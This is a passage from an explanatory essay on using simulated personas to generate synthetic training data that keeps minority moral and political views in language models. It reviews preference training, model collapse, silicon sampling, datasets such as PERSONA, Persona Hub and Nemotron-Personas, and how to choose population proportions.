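# Persona-based synthetic data as a way to keep a range of values in language models

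## What persona-based synthetic data is and what it is meant to protect

Persona-based synthetic data is text that a language model writes while playing different people, and that developers then use to train a model. The description of each person, called a persona, may be a list of demographic details (a 58-year-old Catholic nurse in Ohio), a set of survey answers or a life story, and the person may be real or invented. The developer puts a persona into the model's input, asks a question, saves the answer and repeats this with the next persona.

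Persona-based synthetic data has several uses, one of which is to protect moral and political minorities. The argument is that language models increasingly learn from text written by other language models, which tends to favour views that are already common. Including text from a deliberately varied set of simulated people might keep rarer views from disappearing.

### From continuing text to answering questions

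A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it on a huge amount of human writing, which produces a base model. A base model only continues text. If someone types in a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the internet.

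*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) points out that the training objective for base models rewards matching the proportions of answers in the data. If a tenth of the people writing about a question give a certain answer, the model does best by giving that answer about a tenth of the time. People who write on the internet are not a fair sample of the public, but a base model at least retains the minority views among them.

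Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further, and the result is called a post-trained model. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce good example responses to requests. They then train it on preference pairs. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the request "Please suggest a drink". The model produces two responses, one proposing coffee and the other tea, and a human labeller marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses, and then adjust the first model until its responses score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

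A model trained to score highly may not reproduce the proportions of labellers' preferences. Suppose 51% of labellers prefer coffee and 49% prefer tea. An accurate reward model gives coffee a slightly higher score, and a model that only maximises the score will then propose coffee every time. Developers avoid this extreme by adding a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, though Xiao and colleagues show that the penalty introduces its own bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that labellers also systematically favour familiar text, which gives conventional responses an advantage.

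Direct evidence that post-training narrows the spread of answers comes from models that are now old. Sorensen and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys before and after post-training, and measured how far each model's spread of answers was from that of real respondents (zero would be a perfect match). The distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's Llama 2 13B. The distance hardly changed for OpenAI's GPT-3 on the same questions, and on a personality questionnaire its post-trained version came closer to people. Sorensen and colleagues treat that last result with caution because they could not confirm how the two versions were related. Narrowing is also not inevitable. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models on some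 datasets are more varied than the text they ought to match.

### How a minority view disappears

Synthetic data is model-written text that developers use for training. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes human-written data as a major bottleneck for growing models, which leads developers to train on the output of earlier ones. Developers may keep only the samples that score well, train the next model on them, and use that model to generate the next batch.

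Suppose a model expresses a minority view in 10% of its answers to a question and the majority view in the other 90%, and each round of training squares these two probabilities and then rescales them to add up to one. Squaring gives 0.01 and 0.81, so after one round the minority view's share is 0.01 divided by 0.82, or about 1.2%. The share falls to 0.015% after a second round and to roughly one answer in 43 million after a third.

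The squaring has a source in how preference training works. Xiao and colleagues show that, with the usual penalty at a strength of one, the outcome for two competing responses is

new share of a response ∝ its share in the starting model × its share of the judges' preferences.

If the model and the judges both split 10 to 90, multiplying their shares together is the same as squaring the model's shares. A second round squares the shares again only if the judges have shifted along with the model, as they might if the newly trained model also did the judging. If human judges stay at 10%, the minority response's share falls to 0.14% after two rounds. If the judges are evenly divided between the two responses, that share stays at 10% indefinitely.

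The example is a bad case, but a plausible one. Xiao and colleagues examined two small models and found that the starting model often gave nearly all its probability to one response of a pair, even though the reward model was much more evenly divided. They suspect that differences in length explain some of this, since longer responses have lower probabilities.

A view can also disappear by chance, even when nobody prefers one answer to another. If 1% of a model's answers express a view and a developer draws 100 answers to train on, there is a 37% chance that none of them express it, and a model trained only on that sample could not learn the view from it. Such losses are generally called model collapse. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) summarises research in which repeated training on a model's own output gradually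 removes rare cases and disproportionately affects minority groups. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper, predicts that dominant viewpoints will become even more over-represented with each generation of models.

Researchers disagree about how much of this happens in practice. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses according to which the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be milder under realistic training. Several studies also found that keeping the older real and synthetic data in the training pool prevents complete collapse. A developer who keeps adding fresh human text may never see anything like 0.015%. The danger is greatest when no outside data is added and all the data is selected by one fixed standard.

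### Setting the proportions from outside

With personas, the developer sets the proportions of views in the training data instead of leaving them to the model's habits. For example, a developer might use a census or a survey to decide that 10 of every 100 training examples will come from personas who hold the minority view, and keep that number the same in the next round. These chosen proportions are called the target distribution. Because they come from outside the loop, the squaring can't shrink the minority's share of the training examples from one round to the next.

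In symbols, the share of a view in the data is the sum, over all kinds of people, of

(share of that kind among the personas) × (probability that the model gives the view when speaking as that kind).

The developer fully controls the first factor, but the second depends on the model, and the method works only if the model plays those ten people faithfully. If it gives the majority answer in four of the ten cases, and nobody else voices the minority view, the share is 6%, whatever the quota specifies. If the model trained on that data then plays the personas in the next round, the losses can start compounding again. Ten answers with the right verdict would fill the quota, but the outlook would still be lost if the reasons they gave were an outsider's caricature.

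A theorem by Falahati and colleagues comes closest to a mathematical case for an external quota, though it concerns selection rather than personas. In their set-up, a model produces many candidates, one of two reward functions picks a winner, and the model retrains on the winners. If only one reward function is used, the model moves towards a narrow set of outputs. If the developer picks between the two at random, with fixed odds, the outputs that each function favours can both survive without fresh human data, in shares close to those odds.

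How close depends on leakage, a measure of how much credit one side's reward function gives to the other side's answers. For a minority whose reward function applies 10% of the time, the theorem guarantees a long-run share of at least 5.3% if leakage is 0.05, but no share if it is 0.10. The smaller the minority, the more sharply its judgements have to differ from everyone else's before the theorem protects it. The result also assumes exact retraining, a very large pool of candidates and two views that are both present at the start.

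A developer could instead fix the training objective. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model should end up matching the reward model's preferences. In their tests on two small models, the remaining mismatch fell by 29% on Llama-2-7B and by 41% on OPT-1.3B. But this method preserves the balance of opinion among the labellers, so a group with no labellers gains nothing from it. Personas let the developer choose the population, which is a large part of their appeal.

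### Three meanings of diversity

"Preserving diversity" can mean quite different behaviour in a finished model. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism. Suppose the question is whether adult children must take ageing parents into their homes, and one person in ten thinks this is always a duty.

A model shows Overton pluralism if its answer sets out every reasonable position, including the strict one. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A model shows steerable pluralism if it can take up a requested viewpoint and keep to it, such as that of someone who believes in the strict duty. A model shows distributional pluralism if it gives each answer about as often as a specified population would, so that if 100 people ask it the question, about ten are told that the duty is absolute.

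A model can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A model that gives the majority answer unless asked for another may be perfectly steerable but reflect the population's range of answers very poorly. One that describes all the positions every time will not reproduce the spread of direct answers a population would give. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to satisfy every definition at once.

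The quota of ten in a hundred fits distributional pluralism best, but it shares that approach's drawbacks. The model will often express common opinions even when they are harmful. Someone also has to choose the population, and there is no obvious choice for a general-purpose assistant with users in most countries. If the aim is steerability, the quality of the minority examples matters more than matching the quota, and a developer might reasonably generate fifty. For Overton pluralism, a few well-made statements of the view could be enough, but someone must first decide that the view is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues define an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population agree with it. A view held by a tenth of the public probably qualifies, but one held only by a sect of a few thousand may not, and setting the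 threshold too low creates false balance.

### From simulated survey respondents to training data

Persona-based synthetic data grew out of an experiment in political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) tested whether GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, could stand in for survey respondents. The people whose writing trained GPT-3 were not a cross-section of American voters, so the model might not produce views in the right proportions. The researchers therefore took the mix of people from a real survey and only the answers from the model, a method they named silicon sampling.

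"Out of One, Many" used GPT-3 to simulate the votes of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. GPT-3 was given a short first-person profile of each participant, with details such as race, age, gender, ideology, party and church attendance, and completed a sentence of the form "In 2016, I voted for...". The simulated votes correlated with the real ones at 0.90 for the 2012 election, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020, on a measure for two-way choices where 1 is a perfect match. The match was also close within most of the subgroups checked.

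This was impressive for its time, but it is weaker evidence about minority outlooks than it looks, because the profile included party and ideology, which nearly determine how most Americans vote. Among strong partisans the correlation was almost perfect. Among pure independents, whose profile still gave an ideology but no leaning towards either party, it was 0.31 and 0.41 in the two earlier elections and 0.02 in 2020, when agreement was 53%, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. They claimed a match only between groups, not between a simulated person and the individual behind the profile.

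Later studies have had mixed results. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) cites some in which such profiles approximate group opinion well and others in which they fail systematically, especially for minority and non-Western groups. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (Ong, 2024) notes that simulation is most attractive for groups that researchers find hard to recruit, but those groups also tend to be scarce in the training text.

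*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) automated more of the technique by having language models write the persona descriptions too. The models wrote about 10,000 backstories, which are first-person life narratives used in place of lists of demographic labels. The paper then matched these backstories to the make-up of a target population.

Survey researchers only count the simulated answers, but developers can take the short further step of training a model on them. Mistakes in the answers can then do more than mislead a survey's readers, because the model can learn them and repeat them in what it writes.

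Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, stop just short of that step. They have a base model infer how a given group would answer a set of questions by choosing the answers that best predict one another. They then put these answers in a second model's prompt as examples. The second model predicted the most common answer in a country about as accurately with these examples (71.7%) as with real survey answers (71.2%). Accuracy improved considerably for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil.

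## From a persona to a training example

Training a model on simulated people takes more preparation than surveying them. A developer needs questions on which the people would disagree, and has to turn their views into text suited to SFT or preference training. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) did both in *PERSONA*, aiming to help models serve users outside the majority. They used census records and OpenAI's GPT-4 to produce 1,586 simulated Americans and 317,200 preference pairs.

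### Building the people

Castricato and colleagues built demographic profiles from the American Community Survey, a large continuing survey run by the US Census Bureau. They drew attributes from its microdata, which are the published answers of a sample of individual respondents. Microdata show how age, income, job and birthplace combine in real people. Ordinary census tables give totals, such as how many people are over 65 and how many were born abroad, but rarely show how many are both. The researchers then used GPT-4 to find and reject profiles with contradictions, such as a child earning hundreds of thousands of dollars. This removed about 8.5% of the profiles.

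A filter like this can reject profiles that are unusual but realistic, such as a widow of 19. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo Data Designer*, a report on NVIDIA's software for generating synthetic data, warn that rejecting records can remove rare cases and skew a dataset that was balanced beforehand. They advise developers to examine the rejected records as well as the accepted ones. An 8.5% rejection rate could in principle remove an entire group that makes up 1% of the profiles while barely changing the overall figures for age or income.

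The survey has no questions on personality, religion or politics, so Castricato and colleagues added those details from other sources. They drew scores for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) using probabilities from an established questionnaire. They picked core values, quirks and mannerisms from a list compiled by hand, and GPT-4 filled in the open-ended parts of the profile. One finished persona is a 73-year-old retired manager born in the Philippines, a liberal Democrat and a Christian, who is extremely outgoing, not very agreeable and fond of gardening. Another is a ten-year-old girl whose profile lists her as too young to have political views.

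The census therefore anchors a persona's age and income much more firmly than the values the persona is supposed to represent. This is hard to avoid because, according to *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), large real-world datasets are too fragmented for anyone to reconstruct realistic whole people from them. A set of personas can match the census on every demographic measure and still combine backgrounds and beliefs in ways that are much rarer, or much more predictable, than in the real population.

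### Writing the preference pairs

The questions came from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people in many countries had with language models. Castricato and colleagues dropped anything without a question mark or shorter than five words, and used GPT-4 to remove questions that seemed unlikely to divide opinion. That left 3,868 of the original 8,011. They set aside 868 of these to test models on questions not used in training.

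They then matched personas with questions at random. In the original conversations, some topics came up more often with some kinds of people, and a model trained on data with that pattern might learn to use the topic to guess who is asking. For example, it might answer every question about church schools as though a churchgoer had asked it. Random matching prevents this, but it also produces some odd pairings, such as the ten-year-old asking about tax policy.

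For each match, GPT-4 first answered the question without seeing the persona. Castricato and colleagues treat this generic answer as the one a "representative" user would get. GPT-4 then received the persona, criticised the answer from that person's standpoint and rewrote it. The rewrite went into the dataset as the preferred response and the generic answer as the rejected one. Developers more often generate several answers and ask people to rank them, but Castricato and colleagues worried that a post-trained model's answers would be too alike to reflect the full range of views.

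Here is an invented example in the same format, on the question of ageing parents.

| Part of the example | Text |
|---|---|
| Persona | Age 64, male, white, born in Indiana. Two-year college degree; repairs farm machinery; income $51,000. Married, no children at home. Openness low, conscientiousness high, extraversion low, agreeableness average, neuroticism low. Fixes neighbours' mowers for nothing; pauses for a long time before answering. Conservative, no party, Mennonite. |
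| Prompt | Should I move my mother into my house now that she can't live alone? |
| Rejected response | There is no single right answer. Think about how much care your mother needs, whether your home is suitable, what you can afford, and how the move would affect your health, work and marriage. Assisted living or paid help at home may suit you both better. Ask her what she wants, and talk to a social worker before deciding. |
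| Preferred response | Yes, if you can keep her safe. She looked after you when you needed it, and now it's your turn. Ask family and neighbours to share the work, and bring in a nurse for what you can't do yourselves. |

The preferred response takes a definite stance, gives a reason for it (a debt to one's parent) and looks to family and neighbours for help before professionals. It is also shorter and never mentions the man's faith. Both features follow Castricato and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4 to keep the rewrite subtle, avoid referring to the person's attributes and use fewer tokens than the original. The instructions for the critique also described every persona as someone who prefers short answers and would hate a long one.

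If GPT-4 followed these instructions, the preferred response is the shorter one in every pair, so a model trained on the pairs could improve its score just by writing less. The generic answer is also always rejected, even when it already expresses the persona's view, and no pair compares two personas' answers. If a developer left the personas out of the training input, the most consistent pattern in the data would be that preferred responses are brief and differ from GPT-4's usual answer. With the personas included, the model could learn which changes suit which people, as steerable pluralism requires.

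### What the 96% figure measures

Castricato and colleagues assumed that a persona would always prefer the rewrite. When they had GPT-4 play the persona and choose between the two responses, it chose the rewrite 96% of the time. At that rate, GPT-4 would have reversed the label on about 12,700 of the 317,200 pairs.

GPT-4 wrote both responses and judged them, so the 96% figure shows only that GPT-4 can usually recognise its own attempt to suit a profile. If GPT-4 wrongly associates Mennonites with refusing professional nursing, it could write that refusal into the answer and then prefer that answer when playing the mechanic, though a real Mennonite might prefer the generic advice. We also can't tell from the figure how much of the preference was due to the values in the rewrite and how much to its length.

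In a related test, the judge decided whether answers needed further revision to suit a persona. Answers from models that were not given the persona passed only about 5% of the time. Many Americans would presumably be content with a generic answer to many of these questions, so the judge may have been rewarding answers for being tailored to the persona more than for agreeing with it.

Castricato and colleagues used one model throughout because they were building a benchmark and wanted everyone who used it to measure their models against the same preferences that had generated the data. For training data, Greco and colleagues advise using different models for writing and judging where possible, so that they are less likely to share blind spots. Castricato and colleagues also compared GPT-4's choices with those of people asked to play the same personas, and acknowledge that role-playing may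 work less well for marginalised groups.

They also tested whether any single attribute decided the judge's choices, by adding a fourth attribute to personas that had three and comparing the choices before and after. No attribute dominated, which suggests that GPT-4 was not relying on the persona's party alone. But for some real people, a single commitment does settle certain questions. A strict pacifist's view of conscription hardly depends on their income or hobbies, and an average over many attributes and questions could hide a simulation that gets this view wrong.

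### Personas that supply the questions

Much persona-based data is instead meant to make the tasks in the training data more varied. A language model that repeatedly receives the same request, such as "write a maths problem", tends to produce similar results. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a different persona to each request. The model writes a problem about fuel for a journey when the prompt includes a removal driver, and one about reaction rates when it includes a chemist.

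To build their collection, Persona Hub, Ge and colleagues gave a language model passages of web text and had it name someone who might plausibly write, read, like or dislike each one. For a clinical guideline on giving injections to children, for example, the model named a paediatric nurse. People with little presence on the web, such as young children and beggars, are hard to reach this way, so the model also named people connected with an existing persona, such as one of the nurse's patients. Ge and colleagues repeated this step six times. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,015,863,523 personas, most only a sentence or two long. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes a larger collection of 8.3 billion records, designed for simulating surveys and the use of chatbots, websites and apps.

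To test Persona Hub, Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1.09 million maths problems, each for a different persona, and had GPT-4o solve them. They trained Qwen2-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 1.07 million of the results. The trained model solved 64.9% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 49.6% for Alibaba's own post-trained version, though the two scores may come from different grading methods. This was a large gain for a small model in 2024, but it had nothing to do with values, because the right answer to the driver's fuel problem is the same whatever the driver believes.

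NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas collection takes more care over the population. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, a developer note from June 2026, divides the construction into four stages:

1. A program draws five personality scores and replaces each with a short description.
2. A statistical model of how attributes depend on one another draws age, education, occupation, marital status and location together, based on census tables, administrative records and public surveys. Drawing them separately would produce nonsense such as a three-year-old surgeon.
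3. A language model uses this record to write about the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies.
4. A second request to a language model turns all of this into nine portraits. Seven cover work, money, health, sport, the arts, travel and food, and the other two describe the person in general.

The second stage apparently can't be left to a language model alone. Greco and colleagues report that a version of the US dataset made entirely by a language model failed to reproduce even the distribution of ages. They report that the finished US dataset has one million records, while NVIDIA advertises six million personas in *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025), probably because each record contains several portraits. By August 2026 the collection had ten regional datasets.

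None of the nine portraits is about morality, politics or religion. Some regional editions include more, such as NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-India-Extended*, which has a field for religion. Developers can also add their own fields. Without such an addition, a model answering a moral question as one of the American personas has to guess the person's outlook from details like their job and hobbies.

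NVIDIA uses the personas mostly to vary the situations that its Nemotron models meet in training. In the data for Nemotron 3 Super, one language model plays a user with a given persona and another plays an assistant that has to complete the user's task with software tools. Personas also provide settings for logic problems and vary the requests that the model should learn to refuse. NVIDIA joins persona records end to end to make very long documents, which it uses to train models on long inputs. According to Greco and colleagues, the research institute Ai2 also used the collection, generating about 220,000 instruction examples from it for each version of the SFT data for its Olmo 3 Think models. The Japanese company NTT DATA used it to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, and its model's accuracy on a question-answering test rose from 15.3% to 79.3%.

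NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA-Extended* (2025) lists preventing model collapse among the dataset's uses. This is plausible for rare topics and situations, which appear more often in the data when more kinds of people ask for help. Greco and colleagues report results for the collection on accuracy, safety and similar qualities, but these are not direct evidence that it preserves rare moral views.

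Developers can also combine the two ways of finding people. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model from Meta, describes one mode that draws age, region and personality from set distributions and another that has a model read a passage and suggest several people who might have written it or engaged with it.

### Questions, answers and judgments

How much a persona affects the values in a dataset depends on how the developer uses it. For example, a developer could have a model write a question that the mechanic from the invented example might ask, perhaps about fitting a ramp for his mother's wheelchair, and let an ordinary assistant answer it. This adds a topic to the data, but any values in the answer come from the assistant.

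Alternatively, the model could write the answer as the mechanic, or write one to suit him, as GPT-4 did in PERSONA. His belief in a duty to parents then appears in the text that the new model learns to produce. The model could also play the mechanic choosing between two existing responses. Preference training then pushes the new model towards his choice.

If personas only ask the questions, a quota of personas who hold a view may not make that view more common in the answers. Suppose the assistant defends a strict duty to parents in 1% of its answers, regardless of who asks. That share stays at 1% whether 10% or 50% of the personas believe in the duty. The quota affects the answers only if the assistant adapts them to the user.

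Varied questions can still matter indirectly. Someone whose faith forbids blood transfusions may ask about situations that nobody else would raise, and a model needs examples of such situations to learn how to handle them. But if the assistant always answers from the majority's standpoint, adding more of these questions only trains the new model to do the same.

Judgments show a persona's values directly, but how much they show depends on the responses available. If both responses tell the mechanic to weigh up his options, his choice between them shows very little about his sense of duty. Having a model write a new answer for each persona avoids this problem, but the result then depends entirely on how well the model understands the person.

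One collection of personas can serve more than one of these purposes. Ge and colleagues also used Persona Hub to generate articles written from a persona's point of view. For one of its Japanese models, NVIDIA based both the prompts and the assistant's responses on Japanese personas. The number of personas behind a dataset is therefore a poor guide to the range of values in it.

### How much wider the text becomes

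Researchers have mostly measured whether personas widen the vocabulary and topics of synthetic text. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) found that personas made responses to creative writing prompts more varied in wording, but only when a larger model wrote them. Detailed personas did not noticeably increase this variety compared with simpler ones. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that personas made simulated abusive comments more varied in both wording and topic.

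Ge and colleagues took pairs of personas with very similar meanings, scoring 0.9 on a scale where 1 means practically equivalent, and had a model write a maths problem for each persona. Most of the resulting pairs of problems scored between 0.6 and 0.75 on the same scale, so even small differences between personas led to noticeably different problems. Ge and colleagues conclude that personas can keep synthetic data diverse even at a billion examples.

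They also found that the problems became more alike when every problem had to be about finance and probability, which is less encouraging for anyone interested in values. Much of the variety had evidently come from the freedom to choose a topic, and personas answering the same moral question don't have that freedom. Similarity scores are also a crude measure of disagreement, since "you must take your mother in" and "you need not take your mother in" share a topic and most of their words. A better test would keep the question fixed, collect answers with and without personas, and compare the spread of stances and reasons with those of real people.

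## Deciding which people to simulate, and in what proportions

Before comparing simulated answers with real people's answers, a developer has to decide which people to use. Researchers often leave this vague. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies that used personas and found that 43% aimed to represent an unspecified general population. Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative.

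Suppose a developer wants 2,000 personas from a country where one group makes up 1% of the population. The number of personas from that group depends on the target distribution.

| Target distribution | Personas from the 1% group | Kind of pluralism it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Population shares | About 20 | Distributional |
| Equal numbers from each of ten groups | 200 | Steerable |
| Deliberate oversampling of small groups | As many as the developer wants, say 400 | Steerable |
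| Coverage of all possible views | Enough to include each distinct view | Overton |

### Population shares

For a model that should give each answer about as often as the public does, the obvious choice is to simulate groups in proportion to their share of the population. The developer doesn't have to judge which groups deserve extra attention, and anyone can check the proportions against a census. But small groups get very few personas.

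If a developer draws 100 personas at random, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none will come from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Drawing about 300 personas reduces that chance to 5%.

A sample of 2,000 personas will almost certainly include the group, but its members disagree with one another. If 30% of them reject the group's usual position on some question, the sample will contain about six dissenters, with a 6% chance of two or fewer. Six people can't show much of the variety among dissenters, who may include both reformers and people who find the group too lax. PERSONA's 1,586 simulated Americans would include about 16 members of such a group, about five of them dissenters.

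A developer can remove some of the chance variation by setting quotas, for example by requiring exactly 20 members of a given group. But quotas only cover the groups someone thought to list, and the lists soon become unmanageable. Five attributes with ten categories each produce 100,000 combinations, and 2,000 personas can include at most 2% of them.

### Equal weights and oversampling

Giving every country or group the same number of personas makes sense for a model with users in many places. A country of five million people gets as much material as one of a hundred million, so the model has a similar chance to learn both countries' views.

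Drawing the same number of personas from groups of different sizes gives individuals very unequal weight. For example, *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* drew 1,000 personas from each US state, which gives a resident of Wyoming nearly seventy times the weight of a Californian. That suits a simulation of presidential elections, which Americans decide state by state, but a developer who pooled the personas as a sample of national opinion would have to correct for the unequal weights.

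The effect of equal weighting also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Counting Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox Christians as three groups instead of one triples the number of Christian personas. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, has a similar problem with the options in a vote. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, its supporters may split 26 to 26, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Some voting rules are unaffected by such duplicates, but equal weighting is not, so the developer needs a reason for dividing the groups as they do.

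Oversampling is more selective. The developer gives certain small groups more personas than their population shares would. If the 1% group has 400 personas instead of 20, its dissenting wing grows from about six to about 120. Reaching about 120 at population shares would take 40,000 personas in total.

Survey researchers often oversample in this way and then correct the totals. The developer could do the same during training by giving each answer from the 400 members a weight of 0.05 and every other answer a weight of about 1.24, which brings the group back to 1% of the total. A developer who only wants steerability can skip the correction if each training example includes its persona. The model can then learn how members of the group differ without treating their views as everyone's. If the developer leaves out both the personas and the correction, a group that makes up 1% of the population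 supplies a fifth of the answers.

Oversampling helps only if the extra personas differ from one another. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that a simulation can represent a neglected group more often and still portray it as a homogeneous stereotype. If a developer increases a group from 20 personas to 400 and the model plays them all the same way, the data will contain twenty times as much of the stereotype.

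### Why demographics are a poor guide to values

Developers usually define the groups they simulate by demographics, because censuses record them. In the studies Batzner and colleagues reviewed, the most common attributes were gender (25 studies), age (19), and race or ethnicity (17). But a developer trying to preserve moral outlooks needs the right mix of outlooks, which matching demographics doesn't guarantee, because people with the same demographic profile often disagree.

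*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared Korean personas with a survey of real Koreans. In 110 comparisons of which demographic group favoured a position more, the personas matched the direction of the real difference in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in ten. On one environmental question, 32% of personas aged 60 and over were in favour, the lowest share of any age group. In the real survey, 53% of people that age were in favour, slightly more than among those aged 19 to 29. Errors like these may come from the profiles or from how the model portrays older people, but either way, including the correct proportion of older people in the sample would not fix them.

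Demographics may add very little to a profile that already describes someone's values. *ExpertIVS* (2026) gave models written accounts of individuals' values and had them answer the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. Removing the demographic details lowered average accuracy across 12 countries only slightly, from 90.78% to 90.54%. The models also had difficulty inferring a person's demographics from their values.

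A developer could instead set quotas for the values themselves, but the combinations matter as well as the totals. Suppose that 20% of a population attends church every week and 30% wants more immigration. If the developer draws the two attributes separately, about 6% of the personas will be churchgoers who want more immigration. With the same two totals, the real figure could be anything from 0% to 20%, or from 0 to 400 in a set of 2,000 personas. Statisticians call the separate totals marginal distributions and the full pattern of combinations the joint distribution.

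Unusual moral outlooks are often unusual combinations of traits, such as strict religious observance with radical economic views. A developer who knows only how common each trait is can easily miss real combinations or invent false ones. PERSONA added values to its census profiles from separate sources, so it had no evidence of how those values combine with the census traits.

The simplest way to keep the combinations of values that real people hold is to base each persona on a whole person. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) based its personas on about 1,200 respondents to the World Values Survey, each of whom had answered around 290 questions. If one of these personas is both devout and economically radical, a real respondent was too. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) turns survey answers on topics such as tradition and self-expression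 into short descriptions. Both methods can represent only the people who took the survey and the topics it covered. Small groups would also have few members, since a group that makes up 1% of the population would account for about 12 of 1,200 respondents.

Combining attributes more realistically doesn't guarantee that personas will answer more accurately. *MetaPersona* (2026) argues that a synthetic population has to reproduce the way attributes depend on one another, and tests a method of building one. Its personas were the most accurate on one task with all three models tested. But on questions from the International Social Survey Programme, they didn't score best on any reported measure when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played them, and personas with only demographic details had the lowest average error.

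### What happens when a model fills in the person

Where a developer has no data on values, a language model can invent them. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* tested what this does to simulated opinion, using four kinds of persona:

1. The sparsest listed only age, sex, race and state, drawn from Census Bureau data on how these occur together. No language model contributed anything.
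2. For the second kind, a language model added details such as income, education and occupation, choosing from fixed categories.
3. The third also had subjective details, such as political affiliation and leisure interests, which the model wrote freely.
4. For the fourth, the model turned the original sparse profile into an unrestricted description of a person.

Six openly available models helped produce about a million personas, which models then played in simulated presidential elections. The least detailed personas came closest to the real results, and the simulated vote moved further left as the model wrote more of the profile. When Meta's Llama 3.1 70B both wrote free-form descriptions of the personas and played them, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election. Donald Trump won 31 states in the real one. The same leftward shift appeared for 2016 and 2020, and it persisted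 when one model wrote the personas and another played them. One model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right instead.

All four kinds of persona started from the same census profiles, so all of them would have passed a check on age, sex, race and state. But the invented details changed their political answers. The free descriptions were much more positive than the sparser profiles. They often mentioned love, pride, family and community, and rarely hardship. The paper suggests that this cheerful, emotional tone skewed the answers. This is plausible, but the only evidence is that the tone and the votes changed together.

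The sparse profiles also have a serious weakness, which is that two 45-year-old white women in Ohio get the same persona even if one is a socialist and the other a libertarian. Simulations based on these profiles may roughly predict a state's vote but still lose the differences that a developer wants to preserve.

The experiment also doesn't show that detail itself is harmful, since the added details were guesses. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) also has a model elaborate on profiles drawn from census data, and its subtitle claims that a "More Detailed and Realistic Persona Profile Is All You Need". But it studies personality, so its personas could match real people better on that measure and still not match how they vote.

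### Covering the range of views

A developer can also ignore how common each view is and try to include all of them. This suits Overton pluralism, because a model that has to set out every reasonable position needs examples of the rare ones. It is also useful for testing how well a product works for unusual users. However, the resulting data doesn't show how common each view is, and a search for rare personas may produce some that no real person could match.

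Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, aim for coverage by improving the program that writes the personas. A language model turns a short scenario into a questionnaire with two or three dimensions. For a scenario about elderly people in rural Japan, the dimensions were community cohesion, openness to technology and attachment to tradition. The program decides where each persona should fall on these dimensions and then writes a full description. A model plays each persona and answers the questionnaire, and the persona's average answers determine its position in a space with one axis per dimension. A good set of personas for this scenario would include someone who is strongly attached to tradition and also very open to technology.

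Six measures assess how well 25 personas fill this space:

- **Coverage** estimates how much of the space lies close to at least one persona.
- **Convex hull volume** is the size of the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the personas.
- **Minimum distance** is the gap between the two most similar personas, which exposes near-duplicates.
- **Average distance** is the typical gap between any two.
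- **Dispersion** is the radius of the largest empty region, so lower is better.
- **KL divergence** measures how far the personas are from being evenly spread, and again lower is better.

The measures compensate for one another's weaknesses. For instance, two tight clusters at opposite extremes would have a large average distance, but the gap between them would show up in the dispersion.

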